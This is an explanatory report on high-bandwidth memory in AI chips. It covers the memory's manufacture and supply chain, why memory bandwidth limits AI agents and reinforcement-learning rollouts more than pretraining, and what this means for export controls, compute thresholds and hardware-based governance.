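# High-bandwidth memory as a lever for governing and monitoring AI computing power

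## What is high-bandwidth memory, and why might AI be governed through it?

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is computer memory that sits beside the processor in most leading AI chips and supplies it with data. Manufacturers stack thin layers of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, and connect each stack to the processor with more than a thousand very short wires. According to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), the Korean firm SK Hynix developed HBM with the American chip designer AMD and produced the first of it in 2013, and it was first used in a graphics chip for video games. Today every major maker of AI chips uses it. The United States has restricted HBM sales to China since December 2024. Before then, AI hardware policy had mostly targeted processors, and it is an open question whether measures aimed at memory could govern frontier AI any better.

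### What an AI chip consists of

"Chip" can mean either a single piece of silicon, which engineers call a die, or a finished package that holds many dies. An AI chip in the second sense contains one or more logic dies, which do the arithmetic, and several stacks of HBM, which hold the data for it. Each stack has a base die at the bottom, which passes data between the memory layers above it and the neighboring logic die. The logic dies and stacks sit side by side on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon that carries dense copper wiring and does no computing. Packaging is the manufacturing step that joins these parts.

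Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips, sells a generation called Blackwell. According to Handy and Coughlin (2025), a Blackwell package has two logic dies of 814 square millimetres each, 96 DRAM dies in eight stacks of twelve, and eight base dies. Each DRAM die and each base die measures 120 square millimetres. The memory stacks, including their base dies, therefore make up about 88 percent of the package's silicon by area.

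High-bandwidth memory gets its bandwidth from its large number of data wires. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, compare a module of DDR5, the memory in ordinary servers, with a stack of HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory, when both send 6.4 billion bits per second down each wire. The DDR5 module has 64 data wires and delivers 51 gigabytes per second, while the HBM4 stack has 2,048 and delivers 1,638, or 32 times as much. The HBM4 stack also moves about ten times as much data per watt.

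The rest of the design follows from the need to fit those wires in. A circuit board cannot carry so many wires so close together, so the design uses an interposer. The wires also have to be short to save energy and time, so the memory must sit against the edge of the logic die. Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025) point out in *Scaling the Memory Wall* that only two of the die's four edges are free for this, because the other two carry traffic in and out of the package. With so little room along the edge, designers add capacity by stacking memory in layers. Vertical connections called through-silicon vias carry power and data through the layers. These vias take up space, and SK Hynix's ordinary DDR4 fits 85 percent more bits into a square millimetre than its HBM3 does.

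Ma and Patterson list six generations so far:

| Generation | Introduced | Bandwidth per stack (GB/s) | Maximum capacity per stack (GB) | Nvidia chip, with number of stacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 2013 | 128 | 4 | none |
| HBM2 | 2016 | 307 | 8 | V100, 4 |
| HBM2E | 2019 | 461 | 24 | A100, 5 |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 819 | 24 | H100, 5 |
| HBM3E | 2023 | 1,254 | 48 | B100 (Blackwell), 8 |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 2,048 | 64 | R100 (Rubin), 8 |

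The capacities are maximums, and products often fall short of them. The teardown firm TechInsights opened a stack from an Nvidia B300 server and found twelve DRAM dies holding 36 gigabytes, where HBM3E allows 48 (*High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300*). Bandwidth, however, can exceed the standard. The HBM4 standard provides for up to 2 terabytes per second (James, 2025), but the American memory maker Micron advertises more than 2.8.

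### The memory wall

In 1994 the computer scientists William Wulf and Sally McKee predicted that processors would spend more and more of their time waiting for data, because processors were getting faster much more quickly than memory was. They called this problem the "memory wall". Ma and Patterson calculate that between 2012 and 2022 the speed of Nvidia's chips at 64-bit arithmetic rose 80-fold, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold. A 2022 chip therefore needed to do nearly five times as many operations on each byte it received to stay busy.

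HBM is the industry's main answer to the memory wall, but it has not solved the problem. The survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) still treats memory as a tighter limit on language models than arithmetic, and adds that fetching data from DRAM takes roughly a hundred times as much energy as fetching it from memory on the logic die. Patel and colleagues think the shortage keeps returning because each time chips gain memory, developers build larger models and allow longer inputs until the new space is full.

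How much the memory wall slows a chip depends on the task. A language model runs in two stages. In prefill, the chip reads the whole input at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. In decode, it produces the output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each new token, the chip must read from memory both the model's weights and the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for all the earlier tokens. Memory bandwidth therefore usually limits decode, while arithmetic speed more often limits prefill.

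### A part that other companies make

The most important fact about HBM for governance is that it and the logic die are made by different companies in different factories and joined late in production. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the advanced logic dies, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the HBM. *Five Fun HBM Facts*, from the industry newsletter mkwsemiconductors, describes how the memory company or its contractor stacks, packages and tests each unit before sending it off for assembly. A packaging plant, usually TSMC's again, then puts memory and logic together. The research group Epoch AI estimates that factories make the logic dies about 16 weeks before a finished chip ships and that packaging happens about 8 weeks before, so a logic die exists for about two months before it becomes part of an AI chip.

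This is why a policy can target memory at all, as AI Frontiers notes. A country may design and even manufacture its own processors but still need foreign memory to finish them, which is roughly China's position. Epoch AI calls HBM the key bottleneck in production at Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume as late as November 2026.

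Memory is also the most expensive component of an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that it made up 52 percent of component costs for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon's AI chips in early 2024 and 63 percent in late 2025, while logic dies stayed at 13 or 14 percent. HBM has few uses outside AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) notes that advanced logic wafers, by contrast, also go into phones and personal computers. The four companies used more than 90 percent of the world's HBM by value in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic. A restriction on HBM would therefore affect almost no one outside AI, while a restriction on advanced logic has to separate AI chips from everything else made on the same production lines.

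HBM may not remain so separate from the processor. With HBM4, manufacturers have begun to tailor the base die to the processor it will serve, and *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* describes memory makers changing from commodity suppliers into design partners. A tailored stack would be harder to divert to someone else's chip, but it would also weaken the case for a separate HBM policy, which depends on HBM being a separate product.

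### Do the properties that make computing power governable hold for memory?

Compute governance is the idea of steering AI through the hardware it runs on. Its fullest statement is *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). Hardware is physical, whereas data, algorithms and trained models can be copied at almost no cost and cannot be recalled once they are public. Sastry and colleagues argued that computing power is governable because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because its supply chain is concentrated among a few suppliers. They were writing about AI chips and data centres, and their four points do not all apply equally well to memory.

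Of the arguments for governing AI through processors, concentration of production applies best to HBM. Three companies control 97 percent of HBM wafer production, according to AI Frontiers, and Freed, Pilz and colleagues (2026), in *High Bandwidth Memory*, locate the difficult manufacturing steps in a handful of facilities in East Asia. But production of logic chips is at least as concentrated, so memory has no advantage over processors in this respect. TSMC has about 90 percent of advanced production, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Memory does offer a second choke point in different countries, South Korea and the United States rather than Taiwan and the Netherlands.

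Excludability applies only partly to memory. A stack inside one package cannot serve another, so withholding a stack deprives the buyer of its use. But Sastry and colleagues also rely on the fact that most people who use AI chips rent them from cloud companies, which can cut a customer off at any time. Nobody rents memory apart from the chip that contains it, so a seller can refuse to deliver a stack but has no control over it after delivery. Stacks are also small, with a footprint about the size of a fingernail, and The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea* describes how banned memory still crosses the border.

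Memory is quantifiable in the sense that stacks are easy to count, and Sastry and colleagues include memory capacity and memory bandwidth among the measurable traits of a chip. But an HBM4 stack delivers sixteen times the bandwidth of a first-generation one, so a count of stacks means little unless their generations are known. Even a good count of bandwidth is a poor guide to arithmetic speed, the measure used in most existing rules. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to get nearly three times as much computing power as Huawei out of each gigabyte of memory in 2026, and nine times as much in 2028.

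Sastry and colleagues used "detectability" to describe data centres, where tens of thousands of chips draw dozens of megawatts in buildings as large as several football fields. The term hardly applies to memory, since looking for memory adds nothing to a satellite photograph of a data centre. However, almost nobody outside AI buys HBM, so a large order is good evidence that the buyer means to build AI chips, and better evidence than an order for advanced logic wafers. This evidence is in the sellers' sales records, so a regulator needs access to them.

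### Three levers and four aims

A government could use HBM in three ways. First, it could forbid sales to certain buyers, as the United States has done with China. Second, it could record how many stacks leave the factories and follow them through packaging into chips and data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes such tracking for whole AI chips and gives the small number of HBM makers as one reason to think it feasible. Third, the government could use the count of stacks to check a declared count of chips, since each chip model takes a fixed number of stacks.

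The memory itself could also monitor, or even limit, what a chip does. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers future HBM with small processors built in and finds it a promising place for circuits that would do this. HBM holds the model's weights while the chip works on them, so a processor there could take snapshots of the work in progress. HBM is also hard to make, and it varies less between types of AI chip than most other components do. But today's stacks have little or no programmable computing ability, so monitoring would need memory that nobody yet sells, while denying access to HBM or counting it would work with existing memory.

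How high-bandwidth memory should be used as a lever depends on the goal. Denying a rival state the memory is the obvious choice if the aim is to slow that state, and it doesn't require the state's cooperation. If the aim is only to know how much computing power exists, counting the memory would be enough, and it would add to what is now an incomplete record. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's figure of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them, but had identified the facilities that house only 15 percent of the total.

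To verify an international agreement, inspectors would have to bring new chips under supervision, find any that a party had hidden, and make sure that supervised chips did nothing forbidden. Counting memory helps with the new chips, but it does little to find chips built before the counting began. It also cannot show what any chip is computing, which requires some form of monitoring. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews twenty hardware mechanisms, most of them in processors or data centres, and finds that the ones most needed for treaties are the least mature. It cites an estimate that on-chip monitoring would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and 4 more years to reach enough chips.

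The remaining aim is to oversee domestic laboratories. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Ansari observes that regulators rely on developers' own figures for the number of operations and have no independent technical means of checking them. Monitoring could provide one. Denial would add little here, since a government can already use laws and courts against a company on its own soil.

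Some of these aims also conflict. Sastry and colleagues list decoupling among the risks of governing through hardware, because a country that cannot buy a part has a strong reason to learn to make it. If denial drives China to build its own HBM industry, the records of the three current makers will not include the stacks produced there, and a later agreement that relied on counting memory would first have to get inspectors into Chinese factories.

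## Does memory limit AI agents more than it limits training?

Memory bandwidth limits AI agents far more than it limits pretraining, the stage of training in which a model learns from a fixed body of text. Reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model produces outputs and learns from their scores, is closer to agents in this respect because generating the outputs usually takes most of the time. But agents also do work that bandwidth hardly affects, and chips often don't use all their bandwidth, so the difference is smaller in practice than in theory.

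### The roofline model

Engineers use the roofline model to estimate whether arithmetic or memory will limit a task. The model takes two numbers from the chip, its peak arithmetic speed and its memory bandwidth. It takes one from the task: its arithmetic intensity, or the number of arithmetic operations it performs for each byte it reads from memory. Then

> attainable speed = the lesser of (peak arithmetic speed) and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

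At low intensity the second term is smaller, and the arithmetic units spend part of their time waiting for data. The break-even intensity is the peak arithmetic speed divided by the bandwidth.

Nvidia's H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and read 3.35 terabytes per second from memory, so a task needs about 295 operations per byte to use the chip's full arithmetic speed. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under American limits on sales to China. *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists it at 148 trillion operations and 4 terabytes per second, so a task needs only about 37 operations per byte. The H20 has 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic speed but 19 percent more bandwidth, and it holds 96 gigabytes of HBM compared with the H100's 80.

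The break-even point, the number of operations a chip must perform per byte to stay busy, has been rising. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that 16-bit arithmetic speed doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took 3.3 to 3.4 years to double. At those rates, the break-even point doubles about every two and a half years.

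Decode falls far below any of these break-even points. For each new token, the chip uses each weight for one multiplication and one addition. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes, so decode performs one operation per byte. An H100 decoding for a single user can therefore use only about a third of one percent of its arithmetic speed. *LIMINAL* (2025), a performance model of decode on several chip designs, likewise puts arithmetic use at 1 percent or less when a chip serves few users.

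Serving many users at once helps, because the chip can read a weight once and apply it to every user's next token. Eight users give eight operations per byte, and 295 users would keep an H100's arithmetic units fully busy, counting only the memory reads for weights. Storing the weights in 8 bits does not change the 295, because it halves the bytes but the H100 also does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast.

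Prefill and pretraining avoid this problem because all the tokens are available in advance, so the chip can apply each weight it reads to thousands of them. *FengHuang* (2025), a proposal for a new memory system, finds that decode in the Qwen3 model reads roughly 100 times as many bytes per operation as prefill. It also finds that prefill comes closer to being limited by memory in sparse models, which use only some of their weights for each token.

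### How a long context fills the memory

Suppose a model with 70 billion parameters runs on two H100s. In 16-bit form, its weights take up 140 gigabytes, and the chips must read all of them to generate each token. Together the two chips can read 6.7 terabytes per second from memory, so a single user gets at most 48 tokens a second, however fast the chips do arithmetic.

The KV cache takes additional memory. It stores a key and a value for each token in every key-value head of every layer, which the model uses to relate new tokens to earlier ones. Meta's Llama models of this size have 80 layers, with 8 key-value heads of width 128 per layer. At two bytes per number, the cache takes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token, or about 0.33 megabytes. A context of 100,000 tokens therefore takes about 33 gigabytes. The two H100s have only 20 gigabytes left after loading the weights, so they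 could not hold it.

All users share the same model weights, but each cache records a single conversation and is useful only for generating that conversation's next token. Legtchenko, Stefanovici and colleagues (2025) note in *Managed-Retention Memory* that sharing weights also has a limit, because responses become too slow when operators group too many users together. In the Llama models, eight query heads share each key-value head, so the chip performs about eight operations per byte of cache it reads, regardless of the number of users, which is too few to keep even an H20 busy.

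Longer contexts greatly reduce the number of tokens that chips can produce, even though the chips read memory at the same rate. Four H100s running the 70-billion-parameter model would have 180 gigabytes left for caches. The average context on the Chinese developer DeepSeek's service was 4,989 tokens on one day in February 2025, according to company figures reproduced in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*. At that length, the four H100s could hold 110 conversations and produce at most about 4,600 tokens per second in total. With contexts of 100,000 tokens, they could hold five conversations and produce about 220 tokens per second, roughly a twentieth as many.

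Measurements support this account. Adding users eventually stops raising a chip's output. *Mind the Memory Gap* (2025) traced the activity inside the chip and found that, at that point, reading the caches had saturated the memory bandwidth while much of the arithmetic capacity lay idle. Many engineers had assumed that the chip had run out of arithmetic capacity. *SLIM* (2026) measured decode in Mistral-7B, a small open model. The chip used close to 80 percent of its memory bandwidth on average and often nearly all of it, while its arithmetic units stayed well below their peak.

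Newer models have smaller caches. *DualPath* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calculates that when an agent adds 429 tokens to a context of 16,000 to 64,000, Qwen2.5-32B with a 16-bit cache must load 117 to 267 gigabytes of cache for each quadrillion operations, while DeepSeek-V3 with an 8-bit cache must load about 5. In *LIMINAL*, arithmetic does limit DeepSeek-V3 when it serves many users with short contexts, though less so as the contexts grow. Compression does not remove the memory limit for long contexts. The open-source project vLLM (2026), whose software many companies use to run models, reports that the compressed attention layers of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, remain memory-bound and need more resources as the context lengthens.

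### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

Pretraining needs a lot of HBM, but its speed matters less. According to Patel and colleagues, weights, intermediate results, gradients and the optimizer's running statistics all pass through HBM. A common recipe uses about 16 bytes per parameter, excluding intermediate results. For a model with 70 billion parameters, that is 1.1 terabytes, or the memory of 14 H100s. But pretraining performs so many operations on this data that arithmetic speed is more often the limit than memory speed.

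In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model generates several rollouts for each task in a batch, a program or another model scores them, and the system adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The adjusted model then has to generate new rollouts. Generating a rollout is ordinary decode, and *SortedRL* (2026) names HBM bandwidth as the main limit on its speed.

Rollouts take up more of the work as outputs get longer. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports that they took 84 percent of processing time for a coding model and 91 percent for a mathematics model, with responses of up to 16,000 tokens. When the limit was 32,000 or more, the share passed 95 percent. *Seer* (2025) reports 63 to 87 percent across three production workloads, and *SortedRL* reports 70 percent of computing resources at 16,000 tokens. The lowest figures come from *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement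 Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), which reports timings for the first 60 steps of training on tasks from a production service, where responses were shorter. Rollouts took 49 percent of the time, or 58 percent for a version with longer reasoning.

Chips spend some of that time waiting for other chips rather than for memory. In the workloads that *Seer* describes, a few very long outputs account for nearly half the rollout time, and chips that have finished their own share sit idle until those outputs are done. Early in each round, the constraint is often memory capacity. There is too little room for the caches, so the system keeps interrupting requests.

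Training an agent adds further delays. Gao and colleagues used 32 H800s to train a model with 8 billion parameters to fix software. The H800 is a version of the H100 for China, with the same arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth but slower links between chips. An average training step took 366 seconds. Generation took 54 percent of that time, updating the weights took 23 percent, and starting up the software environments in which the agent practised took 15 percent.

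In one of the few direct tests of whether rollouts favour bandwidth, the same team compared six H20s with two H800s, which cost about the same. On mathematics problems requiring long reasoning, the H20s took only 49 to 79 percent as long as the H800s. On a simple visual game with 20 to 100 turns, the H800s were faster, taking as little as 53 percent as long as the H20s. Each turn of the game adds new input but requires little output, so most of the work is prefill. Per chip, an H20 did about 42 to 68 percent of an H800's work on the mathematics. On the game it did as little as 18 percent, which is close to the ratio of the two chips' arithmetic speeds.

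At roughly equal cost, rollouts for a mixture of tasks also ran faster on 72 H800s than on 208 H20s, and fastest on 64 H800s and 24 H20s, with the H20s handling the mathematics and some of the games. Rollouts for agents therefore depend on bandwidth less consistently than rollouts for reasoning do.

Developers nonetheless give rollouts a large share of their hardware. When Gao and colleagues trained a model with hundreds of billions of parameters on more than 3,000 chips, they assigned five chips to generating rollouts for each one that updated weights. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), which describes an agent that operates a computer through screenshots and mouse or keyboard actions, split 512 Nvidia H200 chips equally between the two tasks.

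### Chat and long-running agents

An agent works in a loop. It reads its context, writes a short instruction such as a command to run, receives the result, and adds it to the context before the next step. Reprocessing the whole context at every step would waste computation, so servers keep the KV cache from the previous step and run prefill only on the new text.

Several groups have recorded how agents use memory. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) covers 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex for their own work. vLLM describes the traces behind AgentX, a public benchmark built from real coding sessions. *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (Yuan, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) tests two open models inside Claude Code on five sets of tasks. Wu and colleagues, some of whom work at DeepSeek, recorded agents on coding tasks that took 157 rounds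 on average. DeepSeek's own service, which mixed chat with requests from other companies' software, is a useful comparison.

| Work | Source | Context in tokens | Input read from cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's service, February 2025 | Atlas Cloud | 4,989 (mean) | 56% |
| Agents on coding tasks | Wu and colleagues | 32,700 (mean) | 98.7% |
| Agents on SWE-bench Pro, a software test | Yuan and colleagues | 69,000–80,000 (means) | 85–99.5% across all five tests |
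| Claude Code and Codex sessions | Zhu and colleagues | 119,000 cached (median) | 95.7% |
| AgentX coding sessions | vLLM | 142,000 (median) | above 96% |

Agents' outputs are short. The median step in the sessions Zhu and colleagues collected adds 875 tokens to the context and produces 214. Even so, decode takes most of the time if the caches stay in memory. Yuan and colleagues found that it took 91 to 98.6 percent of their models' running time. But they timed each request separately. A chip can decode for many requests at once, so decode may take up a smaller share of the chip's time.

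DeepSeek reported that its service processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens in one day, and that each server of eight H800 chips handled about 73,700 input or 14,800 output tokens per second. These figures imply about 95 servers for prefill (processing input) and 131 for decode (generating output), so decode took 58 percent of the hardware. The total server count is consistent with the daily cost of $87,072, at $2 per chip-hour, given in Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025).

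Agents can need more prefill than such comparisons suggest. Across all the sessions in *TraceLab*, servers processed about 12.5 input tokens afresh for each output token, compared with 1.6 in DeepSeek's service. While a user reads, thinks and types, the server may delete the cache to make room, and it must then process the old context again. These cache misses caused 3.8 times as much prefill as new input did.

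Too little memory has the same effect. Yuan and colleagues ran a model with 27 billion parameters on two H100s and raised the number of agents working at once. With up to 15 agents, 99 percent of the input came from the cache and the model generated 30 tokens per second for each request. With 20 agents, the caches no longer fit in memory, the share of input reused fell to 17 percent, and the speed fell to 17 tokens per second for each request. If the agents were active equally often in both cases, the 20 agents together produced about a quarter less output than the 15. Prefill still took less than a tenth of each request's time, and most of the harm came from prefill slowing the decode of other requests.

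Operators can move idle caches to ordinary memory or disks, but this may create another bottleneck. Wu and colleagues found chips standing idle because caches were arriving too slowly over the storage network. Spreading that traffic over more of the network connections raised output by up to 87 percent without faster HBM. Adding HBM also helps only up to a point. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* compares Nvidia's B300 with the B200, which has a third less HBM. The B300 kept caches for about 43 million tokens in HBM, compared with 22 million for the B200, and produced somewhat more output, but the two were about equal once the analysts adjusted for cost.

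Chips also leave much of their bandwidth unused. *RPU* (Adiletta, Wei and Brooks, 2026) ran a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on four H100s, serving 32 requests at a time. During decode, the chips reached 32 percent of their peak bandwidth and drew 34 percent of their rated power, compared with 90 percent during prefill. Dividing a model among several chips gives each one small pieces of work, so starting each piece and exchanging results takes up much of the time. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) tested several Nvidia chips with one user and a 7-billion-parameter model. The H100 reached the lowest fraction of its peak bandwidth, and the much cheaper L4 produced tokens at a lower cost. In conditions like these, halving the bandwidth would cut the speed by less than half.

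Longer contexts also slow some providers' agents more than others. In *TraceLab*, Codex's decode speed fell from about 74 tokens per second with 12,000 tokens of input to about 55 with 185,000. Claude's overall speed, measured less directly, hardly changed across most context lengths and dropped only at the longest. Agents also wait for their tools, which took 60 percent of the response time in these sessions. The chips can serve other users in the meantime, but the waiting agent's cache still has to be stored somewhere.

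### What arithmetic thresholds miss

A rule based on arithmetic speed rates the H20 at 15 percent of an H100, which is about right for pretraining but can be far too low for agents. For the median step in *TraceLab* and the same 70-billion-parameter model, four H100s holding as many contexts as fit need about 1.3 seconds of work per step at rated speeds, and four H20s need about 1.5. The H20s take nearly seven times as long over the prefill, but they make up most of the difference in decode by reading memory faster and holding six contexts where the H100s hold four. On these assumptions, an H20 is worth 85 percent of an H100. Gao and colleagues' timings for mathematics rollouts imply 42 to 68 percent, which is a safer guide to real performance and still about three to four and a half times the arithmetic rating.

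The same problem affects estimates of a country's computing power in H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI calculates from arithmetic speed. On paper, Nvidia's B300 has 6.75 times the 4-bit arithmetic speed of the Ascend 950DT, the version of Huawei's newest chip that the company built for decode, but only twice the memory bandwidth. A count of H100-equivalents would therefore understate how useful a fleet of these Huawei chips is for running agents. Ma and Patterson call the very high arithmetic speed of today's leading chips a mismatch for decode.

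American rules have allowed some chips of this kind into China. Patel and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that the rules barred loose HBM stacks but allowed chips that already contained HBM, provided their arithmetic speed stayed under the limit. The H20 itself, however, had needed a licence since April of that year.

Thresholds on training operations, such as the 10²⁵ in the European Union's AI Act, have a related weakness because decode performs few operations per hour of chip time. An H100 serving agents with contexts of 100,000 tokens uses about 2 percent of its arithmetic speed, so even long rollouts of that kind add little to the total. The full run in *Qwen-CUA* made 1,000 updates to a model with 397 billion parameters and took 61,440 chip-hours over five days. Even if every chip had worked at its full 16-bit speed throughout, the run would have used 2.2 × 10²³ operations, or about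 2 percent of the European threshold. The threshold applies to a model's total training, so a model that starts below it could go through many such runs without crossing it.

The effect of a memory limit depends on its form. A cap on each chip's bandwidth would slow agents and rollouts but leave most pretraining unaffected. That may be a reasonable tradeoff if, as Patel and colleagues argue, reinforcement learning is now the main source of progress in AI. A shortage of memory stacks would reduce the number of finished chips, so it would slow pretraining too. Under either limit, a developer could reserve its best memory for decode and use chips with slower memory for prefill, a division Huawei supports by selling two versions of the Ascend 950. When Gao and colleagues used H800s for prefill and H20s for decode, rollouts ran 3 to 21 percent faster than when each chip did both. A bandwidth cap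 would do little to slow agents that read a lot and write little, because arithmetic speed limits them more than memory bandwidth does.

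## Who can make high-bandwidth memory, and how long will that last?

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron will probably still make more than 90% of the world's HBM in 2028. China may stop depending on them while they still dominate the market. China's largest DRAM maker, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), has started to make HBM3E, though most of the HBM3E it has made so far doesn't work.

### How a wafer becomes a stack

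A factory prints memory circuits on silicon wafers, as it would for any DRAM. It then etches deep holes into each wafer and fills them with copper to make the through-silicon vias. Next it glues the wafer to a carrier, grinds the back until the silicon is only tens of microns thick, and adds tiny solder bumps to both sides. The top die of a stack has no vias, and it has bumps on only one side. Patel and colleagues say the tools for making vias are the main bottleneck in converting a DRAM line to HBM. For this reason, the industry now measures HBM capacity by the number of wafers it can put vias through.

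Saws cut the wafers into dies, and bonding machines stack eight or twelve dies on a base die. The vias are about 40 microns apart, so the machines must place each die within a few microns of its intended position. SK Hynix melts the solder for the whole stack at once and fills the gaps with a material it developed with the Japanese firm NAMICS. Samsung and Micron put a film between the dies, then heat and press each layer in turn, which takes longer.

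The three companies depend on a wider group of suppliers, many of which appear in Epoch AI's list of tools for stacking chips:

| Step | Main outside suppliers |
|---|---|
| DRAM wafers | ASML (Netherlands), Applied Materials and Lam Research (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) |
| Through-silicon vias | Lam Research, Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron |
| Thinning and cutting | DISCO and Tokyo Seimitsu (Japan); EV Group (Austria) and SUSS MicroTec (Germany) for the carriers |
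| Bonding | Hanmi and Hanwha (South Korea), ASMPT (Singapore) |
| Base die | TSMC (Taiwan) for SK Hynix's HBM4; Samsung makes its own |
| Inspection and testing | Camtek (Israel), Onto Innovation and KLA (US), Advantest (Japan) |
| Packaging with the logic die | TSMC |

TSMC had about 90 percent of the world's capacity for the last step in late 2024, according to Wang, in *Export Controls and HBM*.

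Small error rates compound in a stack. If each bond succeeds with probability *p*, a stack with *n* bonds succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99 percent per bond, 92 percent of stacks with eight DRAM dies would work, and 89 percent of stacks with twelve. Real yields are lower, because slight unevenness that is harmless in one layer can ruin a tall stack.

Patel and colleagues think even more of the losses come from the wafers, before any stacking. The vias have to carry power to every layer, and DRAM draws a lot of it each time it refreshes its contents. SK Hynix dealt with this in HBM3E by using almost six times as many power vias, which cut one kind of voltage loss by up to 75 percent. Each manufacturer keeps its via layout secret, so a newcomer that buys the same machines still has to work out its own layout.

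A dispute in 2025 showed how much the memory makers rely on a few toolmakers. Hanmi had supplied all of SK Hynix's bonding machines until SK Hynix placed a large order with Hanwha, reportedly at a higher price. In April 2025 Hanmi withdrew its service engineers from SK Hynix's factories. Patel and colleagues estimated that without servicing, SK Hynix would have been unable to ship its main products within months, or perhaps weeks. SK Hynix placed a small order with Hanmi, and the engineers returned.

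### Market shares and plants

SK Hynix took 50 percent of global HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33 percent and Micron 18 percent, according to Counterpoint Research figures in Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). These shares total 101 percent because of rounding, and other companies had almost none of the revenue. AI Frontiers estimated the three companies' combined share at 97 percent in early 2026, but it counted wafers instead of revenue. The two figures probably differ because a company that makes older HBM and discards much of it has a larger share of wafers than of sales.

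The ranking among the three has changed quickly. Wang cites a 2024 Goldman Sachs estimate that SK Hynix and Samsung together held more than 90 percent of the market, so Micron's share has roughly doubled since then. Micron went straight to HBM3E without ever selling ordinary HBM3. Samsung lost ground partly because it disbanded its HBM team in 2019, thinking the market was too small. An experienced DRAM maker can evidently catch up within a few years if it can buy whatever tools it wants.

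In South Korea, SK Hynix makes its HBM in Icheon and Cheongju, and Samsung makes its DRAM in Hwaseong and Pyeongtaek. Micron is an American company, but it has made its advanced DRAM mainly in Hiroshima, Japan, and Taichung, Taiwan. The United States therefore has legal authority over one of the three manufacturers, but little of the production takes place on its soil. A war over Taiwan would disrupt part of the memory supply, along with most of the world's advanced logic and packaging.

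### Rising costs and the shortage of 2026

Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52 percent in early 2024 to 63 percent in late 2025. It calculated this by multiplying the estimated cost of each component by the number of chips produced. If only the memory cost is uncertain, the ranges are 48 to 56 percent for early 2024 and 60 to 67 percent for late 2025. If every cost could be wrong in the least favourable direction, the ranges widen to 42 to 62 percent and 54 to 73 percent and overlap, though the errors are unlikely to all line up this way. Total spending on components rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for roughly $20 billion of the increase.

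HBM, advanced packaging and advanced logic have all been in tight supply since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*. Logic was probably the easiest of the three to get in 2024 and 2025, because AI companies could outbid phone and computer makers for it. Increasing the supply of HBM and packaging required new production capacity.

The memory shortage has since spread to ordinary computers. Manufacturers moved production from standard DRAM to HBM, and AI Frontiers reports that DRAM costs rose by an estimated 50 percent in the last quarter of 2025. HBM needs more wafers for the same amount of memory because its dies hold fewer bits per square millimetre and more of them fail. Patel and colleagues point out that Samsung's poor yields helped push up prices, since the wasted wafers reduced the total supply of DRAM.

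By 2026 even Nvidia, the largest buyer, was cutting back. Early reports put the memory of its Rubin Ultra chip at a terabyte, but Epoch AI cites later reports that Nvidia is considering versions with as little as 192 gigabytes. Reuters reports that Huawei and three other Chinese chip designers raised their prices by 20 to 50 percent as memory costs held back production. Its sources say HBM bought through unofficial channels can cost several times the normal price. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron plan to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on new plants through 2030.

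The shortage gives a newcomer an opportunity. Chinese chip designers currently have little choice but to accept memory that is slower and more expensive than SK Hynix's, which few customers would want in a normal market.

### What CXMT and XMC can make

CXMT is growing, and its 10 percent share of global DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026 made it the fourth-largest supplier. EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production* (2026) describes three main factories in Hefei and Beijing, each able to process about 100,000 wafers a month. HBM is still a small part of its business. AI Frontiers wrote in February 2026 that CXMT was making HBM2, a generation Samsung first produced in 2016, and was developing HBM3.

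Reports since then disagree about how far it has got with HBM3E:

| Date (2026) | Source | Status of CXMT's HBM3E |
|---|---|---|
| 31 August | The Information | Production has begun "in small quantities" |
| About 1 September | Tom's Hardware | Risk production, with mass production possible in 2027 |
| 28 October | Reuters | Samples sent, with limited production expected within two months |
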